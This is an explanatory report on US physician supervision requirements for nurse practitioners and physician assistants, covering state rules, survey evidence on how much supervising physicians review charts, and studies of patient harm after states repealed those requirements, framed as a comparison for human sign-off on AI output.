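# What physician supervision requirements achieve, and what they imply for human sign-off on AI output

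## What does the law mean by physician supervision?

Nurse practitioners (NPs) and physician assistants (PAs) in the United States do much of what physicians do, including diagnosing and treating patients, but train for less time. In many states, an NP or PA may practice only if a named physician oversees the work. This rule is called a supervision requirement, and the physician's duties under it vary widely by state. Hawaii once made physicians review every chart a PA wrote. New York has required a written agreement but let the two people who sign it decide how many charts the physician reviews. States keep changing these rules, mostly to loosen them, and they do so at different times, so researchers can compare what happens to patients with and without them. Rules that require a professional to sign off on an AI system's output use the same arrangement, in which one party does the work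 and another approves it.

### The professions

A nurse practitioner (NP) is a registered nurse with graduate training. To register as a new NP in North Carolina, for example, a nurse must have a master's degree and national certification, and must have completed a graduate NP program. NPs examine patients, order and interpret tests, make diagnoses and prescribe drugs. There were 375,650 NPs in January 2026, according to *Total Number of Nurse Practitioners* (2026), a table from the health policy research organization KFF.

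Nurse anesthetists, who give anesthesia for surgery and other procedures, are also registered nurses with advanced training. The law groups them with NPs, nurse-midwives and clinical nurse specialists as advanced practice registered nurses (APRNs). There are far fewer nurse anesthetists than NPs. In Texas, a survey of state boards published in *38th Annual APRN Legislative Update* (Phillips, 2026) counted 6,401 licensed nurse anesthetists and 46,282 licensed NPs. States often regulate the two professions quite differently, so a finding about NPs may not hold for nurse anesthetists.

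PAs, whom some states now call physician associates, come from medicine rather than nursing. Their classroom teaching is similar to a medical student's, but their clinical training is shorter. Furci's *Physician assistants move from supervision to collaboration* puts it at one year, compared with five for a physician.

The NP and PA professions both date from the mid-1960s, when the country was short of primary care physicians. The population was growing, doctors were moving into specialties, and many rural areas had hardly any doctors. In 1965 Loretta Ford, a nurse, and Henry Silver, a pediatrician, began teaching experienced nurses at the University of Colorado to take on more of children's care. Duke University graduated its first PAs in 1967, and the new profession drew heavily on military medics returning from Vietnam. Zivian Health's *NP & PA Collaboration Law* (2026), a guide from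 a company that sells compliance software to clinics, traces a lasting legal difference between the two professions to these origins. The PA profession's founders intended PAs to work in physician-led teams, and medical boards came to regulate them on that basis. NPs came from nursing, which has its own license and boards, and have moved further toward independence.

### The kinds of rule

The basic form of supervision is the collaborative agreement, a written contract with a physician that the law requires a practitioner to have in order to practice. Under the North Carolina Medical Board's *Quality Assurance Standards for a Collaborative Practice Agreement*, the physician and the nurse practitioner (NP) must sign the agreement, review it at least once a year and keep it at each practice site. It lists the drugs, devices, tests and procedures the NP may use, and includes a plan for emergencies.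 The physician and the NP must be continuously available to each other, but this can be by telephone. An NP who stops working under an agreement loses approval to practice.

North Carolina requires the physician and the NP to meet monthly for the first six months, and at least every six months after that, to discuss clinical problems and ways to improve care. It doesn't require the physician to read a set number of charts. They must sign and date a record of each meeting and keep it for five years in case of inspection. They must also write a plan for evaluating the quality of care for "one or more frequently encountered clinical problems". A practice could presumably satisfy this by reviewing how it treats high blood pressure.

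Other states require physicians to co-sign charts, which means signing a record someone else wrote. Until January 2014, a supervising physician in Pennsylvania had to countersign every patient record a PA completed, within ten days. Houston Harbaugh's *Changes in Pennsylvania Law Eases Countersignature Requirements for Physician Assistants*, a note from a Pittsburgh law firm, explains that the physician may now review a selection of records, based on written criteria, if the selection is large enough to "assure adequate review". Pennsylvania kept the old rule for the periods when a physician knows least about the PA's work, which are the first 12 months after graduation, the first 12 months in a new specialty, and usually the first six months under a new supervisor.

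Hawaii made a similar change in July 2019. It had required physicians to review all the charts of the PAs they supervised. According to Furci, the new law required them to review half the charts of PAs with less than six months' experience and a quarter for those with six months to a year, and was much less demanding after that. Most states had already left co-signing to the practice or would soon do so. KFF's *Physician Assistant Scope of Practice Laws* (2021) lists 36 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) where the practice decided whether anyone co-signed.

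The New York State Education Department's *General Information Concerning Collaboration with Physicians* (2013) states that a nurse practitioner (NP) must have a written agreement and written protocols with a physician, but that no physician has to co-sign the NP's orders or records. If the two disagree about a diagnosis and their agreement doesn't cover such disputes, the physician's view prevails. The physician must review patient records at least every three months, but the rules set no minimum number of records. In January 2015 the state dropped the written agreement requirement for NPs with 3,600 hours of practice, though they still had to maintain a "collaborative relationship" with a physician or a health facility. In 2022 it let them practice independently. AmSpa's *New York bills seek to extend APRN independence*, an update from a trade association for medical spas, reports that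 legislators extended the 2022 change, which was due to lapse in July 2026, to July 2030.

Some rules concern where the physician is. Missouri used to require a supervising physician to practice at the same facility as the PA for four days in every 14. It dropped that rule in August 2019 but kept an initial month, of at least 100 hours, in which the PA works with the physician continuously present. Mississippi is stricter. According to Zivian Health, it requires 960 hours of on-site supervision for a new PA and then, with some exceptions, sets a limit of 75 miles from the physician's main practice.

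A state may also cap how many people one physician can supervise. California recently raised its general limit from four PAs to eight, and Illinois allows seven. KFF found no cap in 15 jurisdictions in 2021. A cap keeps a physician from taking on too many people, but it does not require the physician to give any of them attention.

Full practice authority is the least restrictive arrangement, under which NPs practice and prescribe with no supervising or collaborating physician. States rarely grant it at graduation. Wisconsin opened its path on September 1, 2026. *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that a nurse there must work 3,840 hours as a registered nurse, then another 3,840 in an advanced role with a physician or dentist immediately available for consultation. Each stage must last at least 24 months, and the nurse must then apply to the state board.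 Colorado requires 750 hours after licensing and Virginia 5,400, according to Phillips.

### How many states require what

The American Association of Nurse Practitioners (AANP) sorts the states into three groups, which AANP's *State Practice Environment* (2026) defines. In a "full practice" state all NPs may diagnose, treat and prescribe under the authority of the nursing board alone. "Reduced practice" means a career-long collaborative agreement, or a limit on the setting of some part of the work. "Restricted practice" means career-long supervision, delegation or team management by another clinician. The trade publication Becker's, in *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (2026), lists where the association places each state:

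| AANP category | States | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full practice | 27, plus the District of Columbia | New York, Hawaii, Colorado |
| Reduced practice | 12 | Pennsylvania, Illinois, Wisconsin |
| Restricted practice | 11 | North Carolina, Texas, California |

The list predates Wisconsin's change, and it is not the only defensible count. In the working paper *Toward a Uniform Classification of Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice Laws* (2020, revised 2023), McMichael and Markowitz reviewed statutes and regulations and counted 32 jurisdictions with full practice authority by 2022. The two lists differ on six states. McMichael and Markowitz include Arkansas, Florida, Illinois, Virginia and West Virginia, which AANP leaves out. Florida, for example, frees only NPs in primary care, while AANP requires that the law cover all NPs. AANP includes Kansas, but McMichael and Markowitz do not, because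 its 2022 law had not yet taken effect when they coded it. As a result, two studies of "full practice authority" can place the same state in opposite comparison groups.

McMichael and Markowitz also doubt that it matters much whether a law says "supervision" or "collaboration". The details usually differ, but either way the NP cannot treat patients without a physician's involvement, so they regard the legal effect as the same.

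Nearly all states require PAs to have some level of physician supervision or collaboration, according to *Legal requirements for supervising non-physician clinicians*, guidance from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP). But the rules are loosening quickly. The American Academy of Physician Associates (AAPA, 2026) counted more than 30 state legislative wins by late August 2026. In April, for example, Virginia stopped requiring a written agreement for PAs with more than three years of practice, according to *PA Practice Modernization in 2026*, a roundup by the insurer CM&F Group (2026).

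Physician involvement may still be needed where state law does not require it. Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, covers an NP's services under its Part B only when the NP works in collaboration with a physician, and Reynolds reports that lawyers cannot yet tell whether Wisconsin's newly independent NPs will qualify. Hospitals and clinics can also make supervision a condition of employment. An NP in a full practice state may therefore still have a supervising physician, and repealing a state's supervision requirement may change day-to-day practice less than it changes the law.

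### What the rules are for, and who wants them

The official purpose of physician supervision is to protect the quality and safety of care. North Carolina calls its requirements "quality assurance standards", and Pennsylvania requires physicians to read enough charts to adequately review the physician assistant's work.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' organization, wants to keep the supervision requirements. It believes a physician must be ultimately responsible for managing a patient's care, and a PA should treat patients only under a physician's direction and supervision. It argues that physician involvement leads to better outcomes. The AMA's *Survey Insights* (2025) reports that of 502 NPs polled that summer, 95% practiced on what the AMA counts as a physician-led team, and 88% of those were satisfied with the model. The survey is good evidence that NPs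 like working with physicians but weak evidence for a mandate, because an NP can value a colleague's advice and still object to a law that makes her license depend on having that colleague.

AANP favors full practice authority everywhere and notes that the National Academy of Medicine and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing recommend the same model. AAPA holds that state law should not require a specific relationship between a PA and a physician. It does not oppose collaboration or chart review, but wants each practice to decide on them based on the PA's experience and the kind of patient. AAPA's *Chart Cosignature*, a 2019 position paper, says that physicians co-signed charts in the profession's early years to show that they were overseeing PAs, and argues that a blanket requirement now takes time away from patients.

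### Three things "supervised" can mean

A patient who learns that a physician supervised her care might take that to mean that someone is answerable for it. North Carolina's rules create this kind of supervision when they require the North Carolina Medical Board and the state's nursing board to receive the physician's assurance that the NP is qualified for the work in the agreement. The assurance concerns a person, and a physician can give it honestly without opening any particular patient's record. (Whether the physician also pays when care goes wrong is a separate question, on which states differ.)

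She might instead take it to mean that the NP or PA had someone to ask. Rules on continuous availability and the second stage of Wisconsin's path ensure this, and rules on distance mostly do too. Having someone to ask helps when the clinician recognizes that a case is difficult, but not when the clinician has missed a mistake and so doesn't know to ask.

Or she might think that a physician looked at what the NP or PA did. Most people probably understand supervision this way, and it is the only one of the three kinds that can catch an error the NP or PA hasn't noticed. Few of the rules require it. Pennsylvania and Hawaii tried to with full chart review, and the percentage rules that followed require it for a sample of charts. North Carolina's meetings can take place without anyone opening the chart of a patient seen that morning.

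Even a co-signature doesn't reliably show that the physician looked at the work. Physicians often sign after the patient has left, and AAPA's position paper recommends that electronic record systems let them co-sign "quickly and conveniently". That is reasonable for a busy clinic, but it also makes it easier to sign without reading. Supervision is nominal when it meets the rule on paper but the physician examines little or none of the work. We can't tell from the statutes how common nominal supervision is. McMichael and Markowitz reviewed a quarter-century of them and noted that there was no systematic evidence that clinicians comply with chart review and on-site requirements.

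## How much of the delegated work do supervising physicians see?

Most of what researchers know about day-to-day supervision comes from asking nurse practitioners (NPs). Jennifer Perry and Chandra Speight surveyed 1,486 NPs in North Carolina. *NPs Have Little Interaction With Supervising Physicians*, a summary in the urgent care journal JUCM, reports that 45.2% said their supervising physician never reviewed their notes or care plans. For 34.8%, the physician had not been at the same practice site in the previous six months, and another 9.8% rarely saw their supervisor. Nearly two-thirds never saw a patient together with the physician.

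All of this can be legal, since the state sets no minimum number of charts for physicians to review. *How many charts must a collaborating physician review*, a compliance guide by Turitzin, notes that the state does require review of certain orders and of the drugs an NP prescribes. A physician could probably review both without opening the visit notes.

The twice-yearly meetings the state requires don't guarantee much oversight either. An NP named Brinson told the Carolina Journal that she drove to Durham after ten-hour days for "a nonsense meeting where we make up stuff to talk about". She wrote the record, the doctor signed it, and she paid the doctor. The state audits practices at random, but the North Carolina Medical Board's *Supervision of midlevel practitioners*, an older article for licensees, explains that half of the audits are forms the practice fills in and mails back, so Brinson's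 paperwork would probably pass.

Perry and Speight's numbers may be unreliable. Both are NPs, and they presented the survey at the annual meeting of AANP, which campaigns against supervision requirements. JUCM gives no details of how they recruited respondents, and if NPs volunteered, those most annoyed by the rules may have been the most likely to answer. An NP also may not know when a physician has opened her notes.

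But a survey with better sampling had almost the same result. For *The Economic Burden and Practice Restrictions Associated With Collaborative Practice Agreements* (2019), Martin and Alexander surveyed a random sample of advanced practice nurses, 80% of them NPs, in 29 states that restricted at least one type of advanced practice nurse. Of the roughly 6,270 respondents who worked under an agreement, 56.6% said their physician reviewed medical records. About 40% had a physician who worked outside their facility, and only half talked with the physician in person at least once a month. Martin and Alexander work for the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, which also favors full practice authority, so this isn't a neutral source either. The 56.6% probably overstates how much physicians read, since a physician who looks at five charts a year counts the same as one who looks at all of them.

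Rudner and Kung (2017), in *An Assessment of Physician Supervision of Nurse Practitioners*, used an anonymous online survey in Florida to ask how much of the time the physician was on site, what percentage of records the physician reviewed, and what percentage of patients the nurse practitioner (NP) had to consult about. More experienced NPs had less oversight on all three measures, but some NPs with no experience had no physician oversight at all, while some with more than 20 years had a lot. Florida law allows this variation. Like North Carolina, Florida sets no number or percentage of charts to review, according to Turitzin, in *How many charts must a collaborating physician review for a Florida NP*, and leaves the NP and the physician to write their own protocol.

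### How 95% of NPs can be on a physician-led team

The American Medical Association survey counted 95% of NPs as practicing on a physician-led team, which seems to conflict with the evidence above. Much of the difference comes from how the AMA counts. Its 95% includes any NP who meets at least one of three conditions: working with a collaborating or supervising physician (78%), working as part of a physician-led team (75%), or having a written practice agreement with a physician (72%). A physician can satisfy any of these conditions without reading a chart.

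The AMA's definition of a physician-led team is broad enough to include Deborah Varnam, an NP in North Carolina. Hoban (2019) reports that Varnam has run her own clinic since 2006 and employs another NP and about half a dozen support staff. She pays a physician about $1,000 a month for his signature every six months.

The 95% includes more than paperwork. Three-quarters of the NPs said they worked as part of a physician-led team, which is more than having a contract on file, and 98% saw a benefit in discussing complex cases with physicians. The American Medical Association also found that 35% had changed specialty at least once and that NPs often relied on physicians to learn their current specialty on the job. The nursing side's own data support this. In Martin and Alexander's survey, 93.7% of respondents with an agreement had discussed at least one case with a member of their physician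 team in the past month.

So the surveys are compatible. Most NPs talk to physicians about patients, and a large minority have a supervising physician who never reads their notes. The physician an NP talks to may not be the one who signed her agreement. This could also explain why 59.8% of the North Carolina NPs disagreed that having a supervising physician helped them practice effectively, while 88% of the NPs whom the AMA counted as team members were satisfied with physician-led care.

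### What the law changes in daily practice

If a supervision requirement produces only signatures, repealing it should change little about how NPs work. The best national evidence suggests that the requirement does make some difference. *State full practice authority regulations and nurse practitioner practice autonomy* (Slade, DePriest and colleagues, 2025) used a 2018 federal survey of 20,830 NPs. NPs in states with full practice authority were twice as likely to have no physician collaborator, and more than twice as likely to work in a clinic with no physician on site. They also had more autonomy on four other measures, though these differences were smaller. The gaps were larger in states that had had full practice authority for more than ten years.

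The law may not explain all of the difference between states. States with few doctors have more reason to grant full practice authority, and their NPs would more often work without a physician nearby regardless of the law.

AANP's *Research Snapshot* (2025), which draws on surveys of 7,251 full-time NPs in full practice states, found that many still had a practice agreement. The share was 32% in states that grant full authority at licensing and 54% in states that first require a period under an agreement. Agreements were less common where the law was older. Among states that grant full authority at licensing, 55% of NPs had one where the law was at most five years old, compared with 31% where it was more than ten years old.

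In the states that grant authority at licensing, about 80% of NPs with agreements said their employer required one, 14% said insurers did, and 8.5% said state law did. The last answer suggests that some NPs don't know their own state's rules.

Hospitals can require a physician's sign-off even where state law does not. *Impact of State Scope of Practice Laws* (2015), written for ASPE, the policy office of the US health department, reports from interviews in several states that hospital or facility bylaws in Washington and New Mexico could still require a physician to sign off on paperwork, although both states had full practice authority. After Nevada dropped its collaboration requirement, pressure from other physicians may have led some employers to keep paying physicians to collaborate.

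In states with stricter laws, many NPs feel independent. Teotia summarizes a study of NPs in the mid-Atlantic region based on the 2022 round of the federal survey. In Virginia, which AANP doesn't count as a full practice state, 68% reported full autonomy at work, compared with 84% in Maryland, which AANP does count. The difference is real but much smaller than one would guess from the two states' laws.

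A policy change in Massachusetts was closer to an experiment. Before the pandemic, a physician there had to review a subset of each NP's prescriptions afterward, and every initial prescription for a controlled drug within 96 hours. On March 26, 2020, an executive order suspended supervision for NPs with at least two years' experience. In *The Effect of Supervision Waivers on Practice*, O'Reilly-Jacob and Perloff (2021) surveyed 391 NPs about two months later, using a state NP organization's mailing list.

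Three-quarters of respondents did not think the waiver had improved their clinical work. For 17%, the employer had kept its own restrictions. Others described the earlier supervision as infrequent, delayed and brief, so losing it made little difference. The quarter who did see an improvement mentioned, for example, no longer having to keep chart logs or send notes for co-signature. Psychiatric NPs were the most likely to report an improvement (13 of 25), perhaps because they prescribe so much.

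The researchers asked only whether the waiver had helped, so the survey doesn't show whether physicians had been catching mistakes that now got through. Employers also had little reason to rewrite their policies for a temporary order during an emergency. Still, most of these NPs barely noticed the change, even though they were on an advocacy group's mailing list and had good reason to welcome it.

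### The time it takes to read the charts

Time is an obvious reason for physicians not to read every chart. If one physician supervises four NPs who each see 20 patients a day, reading all 80 charts at three minutes each would take four hours.

These inputs are illustrative, but 20 patients a day is plausible. *Emergency Physician Assessment of Productivity and Supervision Practices* (Schreyer, Kuhn and Norton, 2025) found that emergency physicians treated an average of 2.6 patients an hour, or about 21 in an eight-hour shift. At that pace, a physician who spends four hours reading charts sees about ten fewer patients.

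Some states allow much larger loads. In 2021 Florida raised the number of PAs one physician may supervise from four to ten. Ten PAs with 20 patients each would produce 200 charts, which would take ten hours to read. North Carolina doesn't cap the number of NPs one physician may supervise (Turitzin, *How many nurse practitioners can a physician supervise in North Carolina?*).

In an essay on KevinMD, a site for clinicians' essays about their work, emergency physician Edwin Leap says that lawyers and consultants all tell physicians to read every chart a PA or NP writes under their license. But Leap and the PAs are already working as fast as they can, and Leap has no time to review a PA's work unless the PA asks for help with a complex patient. Physicians at Leap's workplace sometimes audit a percentage of charts each month, which Leap considers worthwhile but "very incomplete". Leap fears one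 day signing off on a dangerous mistake.

Other emergency physicians report much closer supervision. In Schreyer and colleagues' survey, direct supervision, in which the physician personally evaluates every patient the other clinician sees, accounted for 59% of visits. That figure covers physicians in training as well as NPs and PAs, and the respondents tended to supervise trainees directly. Only 196 of about 4,000 physicians replied, and those who supervise carefully may have been more likely to do so. Their answers about safe ratios are more informative than the 59% figure. For direct supervision of NPs and PAs, the most common answer was one per physician. For indirect supervision, in which the physician discusses every patient but may not see them, 60 of the 196 said no ratio was safe. An employer who followed this advice would save little physician time by hiring NPs and PAs.

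Physicians elsewhere seem to face the same limit. *Clinical associates and access to healthcare in the Eastern Cape province*, a small South African survey, found that 55% of clinical associates, who do similar work to PAs, had no direct supervision from a doctor. Of those without constant supervision, 95% said the doctors were busy with other work. In the Netherlands, *An activity analysis of Dutch hospital-based physician assistants and nurse practitioners* found that NPs did 64% of their tasks, and PAs 68%, without supervision or consultation. Their consultations with physicians averaged six minutes, twice the three minutes assumed above for reading a chart, but clinicians can save consultations for the patients they are unsure about.

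### How many errors can chart review avert?

For chart review to avert the harm from an error, the physician has to examine the faulty chart, notice the fault, and do so early enough to help the patient. The share of errors that review averts is therefore a product:

**share of errors averted = coverage × sensitivity of review × chance that the finding comes in time**

Coverage is the share of the delegated work that the supervisor examines. Sensitivity is the chance that a reviewer notices an error in a chart they examine. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a physician reads 10% of the charts and notices half of the errors in them, always in time. Review then averts 0.10 × 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.05, or 5% of all errors.

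Because the factors multiply, a low value for any one limits the result. If the physician never opens the notes, as 45% of the North Carolina NPs reported, chart review averts nothing, however good the physician is. If the physician reads every chart with the same care, review averts 50%. The 5% figure is low because the physician reads so little, and it isn't evidence that close supervision doesn't work.

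The 5% figure generously assumes that every finding comes in time to help the patient. New York's rules, for example, have allowed three months between reviews. A physician who reads a chart three months after the visit can still act on untreated high blood pressure, but can't correct the wrong antibiotic for an infection that has already ended. If only half of the findings come in time, the figure falls to 2.5%.

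Even careful chart review will miss some errors, because a chart contains only what the clinician noticed and wrote down. In one case that the North Carolina Medical Board reviewed, a PA failed to diagnose an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, and the patient later died. The supervising physician had signed off on the PA's diagnosis. The signature doesn't show whether the physician didn't read the chart, read it and missed the problem, or read a chart in which nothing pointed to an aneurysm.

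A physician can avert more errors than the formula predicts by choosing which charts to read. The formula assumes random selection, so a tenth of the charts contains about a tenth of the errors. If the physician instead picks new graduates' charts and risky prescriptions, and that tenth contains 30% of the errors, reviewing it averts 15% of all errors. The formula also omits errors that never happen because an NP asked for advice or learned from earlier feedback. Given how many NPs discuss cases with physicians, this benefit could easily exceed that of chart review.

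When time is short, there is also a trade-off between coverage and sensitivity. Reading eight of the 80 charts at three minutes each takes 24 minutes. A physician who has to sign all 80 in the same time has 18 seconds for each. Coverage rises to 100%, but the physician would have to notice one fault in 20 at that speed to catch the same 5% of faults as careful reading does. A physician might notice a wrong dose in 18 seconds, but probably not a missed diagnosis.

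## Do patients fare worse when nurse practitioners no longer need a supervising physician?

Between 1998 and 2019, 20 states stopped requiring physicians to oversee nurse practitioners (NPs). Most studies of these changes have found no increase in harm to patients, and some have found fewer deaths. But the available measures of harm are crude, and not all the results are reassuring.

### Comparing states that changed the law with states that didn't

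A simple before-and-after comparison would be badly misleading, because malpractice payments fell so much between 1998 and 2019 that almost any law passed in those years would seem to have made physicians safer. *Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice and Patient Harm* (Markowitz and Smith, 2023) reports 1,972 payments per 100,000 physicians in 1998 and 214 in 2019. The 2019 figure is low partly because reports of recent cases were still arriving.

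Researchers therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in states that altered a rule with the change in states that did not. Suppose malpractice payments fall from 50 to 40 per million residents in a state that drops its supervision requirement, and from 60 to 54 in states that keep theirs. The estimated effect of dropping the requirement is −10 − (−6) = −4 payments per million. Markowitz and Smith use a version based on ratios. In this example, payments fall to 40/50 = 0.80 of their earlier level in the first state and 54/60 = 0.90 in the others. The ratio is 0.80/0.90 = 0.89, so the estimated effect of dropping the requirement is an 11% fall in payments.

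The method assumes that without the new law, both groups of states would have followed parallel trends. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the trends were parallel in the years before the change. The groups don't have to start out alike, because the subtraction removes constant differences between them, such as one state always having fewer doctors than another. But if a state caps malpractice damages in the same year that it stops requiring physician supervision of NPs, the method can't separate the two effects. Markowitz and Smith found only one such overlap, in Idaho.

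States also changed their laws in different years, which complicates comparisons between them. A study that compares Illinois, which changed its law in 2019, with New York, which changed its law in 2015, treats New York as a stable baseline when the New York law may still be having new effects. *The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes* (Ahn, 2025) avoids this by comparing each state that changed its law only with states in its region that kept their rules. For example, it compares New York with Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Massachusetts.

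Even a perfect comparison would measure the effect of repealing the requirement, not of ending supervision, since many NPs keep their agreements.

### Malpractice payments and disciplinary actions

Markowitz and Smith looked for harm in the National Practitioner Data Bank. Insurers must report malpractice payments to it, and licensing boards and hospitals must report disciplinary actions. The two economists counted payments by the year of the alleged error, from 1998 to 2019, and left out states that had full practice authority the whole time.

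Their model estimates a coefficient β for full practice authority, and the percentage change in payments is e^β − 1. For NPs, β was −0.247, a fall of 22%, but the standard error was 0.184, so the true effect could easily be zero. The table gives this and some of their other estimates, with confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors. Each interval shows the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

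| Payments | Average per state per year before the change | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPs, all cases | 1.96 | −22% | −46% to +12% |
| NPs, deaths | 0.67 | −14% | −37% to +18% |
| NPs, major permanent injuries | 0.26 | −41% | −64% to −2% |
| NPs, minor permanent injuries | 0.19 | +48% | −17% to +165% |
| Physicians, all cases | 174 | −24% | −37% to −8% |
| Physicians, deaths | 44 | −18% | −37% to +8% |

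The first row is the most important, and it is good evidence against a large increase in payments for NPs' errors. The data still fit an increase as large as 12%, which would be about one extra payment every four years in an average state. Counting payments per licensed nurse instead of per resident, and stopping at 2018, raises that upper limit to about 21%. The rows for particular injuries have too few cases to show much either way.

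As a check, Markowitz and Smith ran the same analysis on registered nurses, whom the NP laws don't affect, and found no significant change in payments. If those payments had also changed, something other than the laws would probably have been responsible.

The disciplinary data cover 2010 to 2019, when 16 states changed their laws. Reports of unsafe or substandard care by NPs rose by 6%, or 0.04 reports per state per year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Reports of prescribing violations didn't change significantly either. Regulatory violations, such as poor record-keeping or working outside the permitted scope, rose by 56% for NPs and fell by 25% for physicians. The increase for NPs was only marginally significant, and both effects largely disappeared when Markowitz and Smith looked at the results year by year.

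Disciplinary reports miss any harm that never reaches a board or hospital, and they are very rare. In two-thirds of state-years, no NP had a report for unsafe care. Some states also moved enforcement from the medical and nursing boards jointly to the nursing board alone when they stopped requiring physician supervision. If the nursing board is stricter or more lenient than the two boards were together, the number of reports could change even if the quality of care stayed the same.

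Markowitz and Smith count a state as having full practice authority even if new NPs must first work under a physician, reasoning that new NPs are a small part of the workforce. This is sensible for estimating an average, but we can't conclude from their results that new graduates are safe without supervision.

### What malpractice payments miss

Malpractice payments have some connection to real errors. Markowitz and Smith cite an audit of closed claims in which 73% of patients injured by an error received compensation, while 72% of those whose injuries did not come from an error received nothing. But the audit covered only people who made a claim. A patient who never learns that an NP missed a diagnosis won't sue, and a patient whose infection lasts an extra week probably won't find a lawyer to take the case.

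Payments are also reported to the data bank late, on average four years after the error, and some harms take longer than that to discover. Some payments are never reported. A practitioner who pays out of pocket is exempt from reporting, and so is one who is dropped from the case, with the patient's agreement, before a corporate co-defendant such as a clinic settles.

The hardest problem with using malpractice payments to measure NPs' care is that a payment for an NP's mistake may go on a physician's record. Where the law requires supervision, a court may hold the physician liable for the mistake even if the physician never met the patient. Where it doesn't, and the physician doesn't employ the NP, only the NP is liable. Repeal might therefore shift payments from physicians to NPs, so NPs' payments could rise even if their care stayed the same.

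Malpractice payments for physicians fell by about 41 per state per year, but payments for NPs didn't rise. If all 41 had been for NPs' mistakes and had moved to the NPs' records, the average state would have gone from two NP payments a year to 43. An earlier study, *The Extraregulatory Effect of Nurse Practitioner Scope-of-Practice Laws on Physician Malpractice Rates* (McMichael, 2017), also found a drop in physician payments, of as much as 31%, using data from 1999 to 2012.

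Some patients may not sue if there is no supervising physician to sue. The same errors would then lead to fewer malpractice payments, and care would look safer in the data than it is. There is some evidence that payments depend on which defendants are worth suing. When states abolished the rule that lets a patient collect all the damages from any one defendant, Markowitz and Smith found that payments for physicians fell and payments for NPs rose.

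Liability for supervision probably can't explain the whole 24% drop. In a study of claims against internists that Markowitz and Smith cite, failure to monitor subordinates such as nurses accounted for 13.5% of paid claims. That is well short of 24%, although within the confidence interval. Physicians may also have changed how they practice once they had to compete with independent NPs, or the states that changed their laws may have differed in some way the model doesn't capture. The drop shows that repeal improves physicians' malpractice records, but it is weak evidence that patients are safer.

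### Sicker patients, more diagnoses and slightly worse health scores

Ahn used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a national household survey, to study 14 states that changed their laws between 2010 and 2019. The survey records whom people saw for care, why they went, and how healthy they felt, so it includes ordinary problems that never lead to a lawsuit.

The biggest change was in who saw NPs. People who already had three or more chronic conditions made 0.29 more NP visits a year after the law changed, a 46% increase from 0.64. Healthier people didn't go significantly more often. The 46% is approximate because the survey often doesn't distinguish NPs from registered nurses, and patients sometimes think their NP is a doctor.

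If sicker patients moved to NPs, malpractice payments for NPs would probably rise even if the quality of their care hadn't changed. The lack of a visible increase is therefore somewhat more reassuring than it looks on its own.

Doctors and NPs also diagnosed more chronic disease. Among people with at most two earlier conditions, the chance of an arthritis diagnosis rose by 2.2 percentage points. For diabetes, the increase was about eight points greater among people with three or more conditions than among healthier people. These estimates aren't very stable. *Who Benefits When Nurse Practitioners Gain Independence*, Ahn's 2026 summary of the research, puts the increase in high blood pressure diagnoses among healthier people at 3.4 points. The October 2025 paper put it at about half a point.

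Health scores didn't improve. In the healthier group, self-rated physical health fell by 0.61 points on a 100-point scale and mental health by 0.50. Ahn considers the physical decline too small to matter clinically. In the sicker group, both scores had returned to their starting levels by the fourth year. Emergency visits rose by 0.01 a year in the sicker group and 0.02 in the healthier group, compared with an average of about 0.2 visits per person. Ahn found no evidence that hospital stays increased.

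These results might mean NPs are finding disease others had missed. A person who has just learned that she has diabetes may rate her health lower and go to the emergency room sooner, even though the diagnosis helps her. The results might also mean NPs are diagnosing disease that isn't there or treating it badly. Ahn can't distinguish these explanations, partly because the survey follows each person for at most two years. It would also miss rare disasters and any harm that takes several years to appear.

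Ahn's estimates imply that prescribing at NP visits fell slightly after the reforms, but by less than at doctors' visits. In Ahn's model, the chance of getting a prescription at a doctor's visit fell by 5.8 percentage points. Ahn reports a 4.3-point increase for NP visits, but this is relative to doctors' visits. The average for all visits was 27.7%. About 40% of the relative increase was in drugs that act on the central nervous system, which include painkillers.

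Ahn also checked whether NPs followed the guidelines for infections. Antibiotics don't work against viruses, so prescribing more of them for viral infections would be a bad sign. NPs' antibiotic prescriptions for these infections rose by an estimated 21 points relative to doctors' (standard error 14, 95% confidence interval about −7 to +48). Their antiviral prescriptions at the same kind of visit fell by 26 points relative to doctors', but this was only marginally significant. These are the most worrying results in the study, but they are too imprecise to show that care got worse.

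Diagnostic testing, at least, didn't fall significantly, so there is little sign that independent NPs were skipping tests.

### Deaths, mental health and emergency visits

Earlier studies mostly looked at the health of everyone in a state. In *Just What the Nurse Practitioner Ordered*, Alexander and Schnell (2017) studied what happened when 18 states let NPs prescribe without a physician between 1990 and 2014. They used death records and a telephone survey that asked more than six million people how many of the past 30 days their mental health was "not good".

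People reported 0.17 fewer bad days a month after the change (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.30), a 5% improvement. The result disappears when the model allows each state its own long-run trend. Alexander and Schnell think this is because so little variation remains in the data. Their explanation is plausible, but the improvement might also have happened without the law.

The measure of deaths combined suicides with accidental poisonings and some other deaths that may conceal suicides. The average county had 1.7 fewer such deaths per quarter, out of 51, but with a standard error of 1.9 the change isn't statistically significant. A year-by-year analysis does show a significant fall. The effect was clearest in counties with few psychiatrists, which had an estimated 5.8 fewer deaths per quarter.

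That last number can't be right. In the states that changed their laws, the average county with few psychiatrists had about 75,000 people and 6.4 of these deaths per 100,000 people per quarter, which comes to about five deaths, fewer than the law supposedly prevented. Alexander and Schnell describe the effect as 11% of the mean, but that is the mean for all counties, which are much larger on average. When they used death rates instead of counts, the effect was smaller and less precise but in the same direction. Their evidence gives some reason to think that independent prescribing helped in these areas, but it doesn't provide a believable estimate of how much.

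McMichael has found larger benefits. *Supply-Side Health Policy* (2023) examines deaths from 2005 to 2019 that timely health care could have prevented, and finds 12 fewer per 100,000 people after states relaxed their NP rules. That would be 1,200 fewer deaths a year in a state of ten million people. McMichael (2021) finds that opioid-related deaths fell by 5% to 11%.

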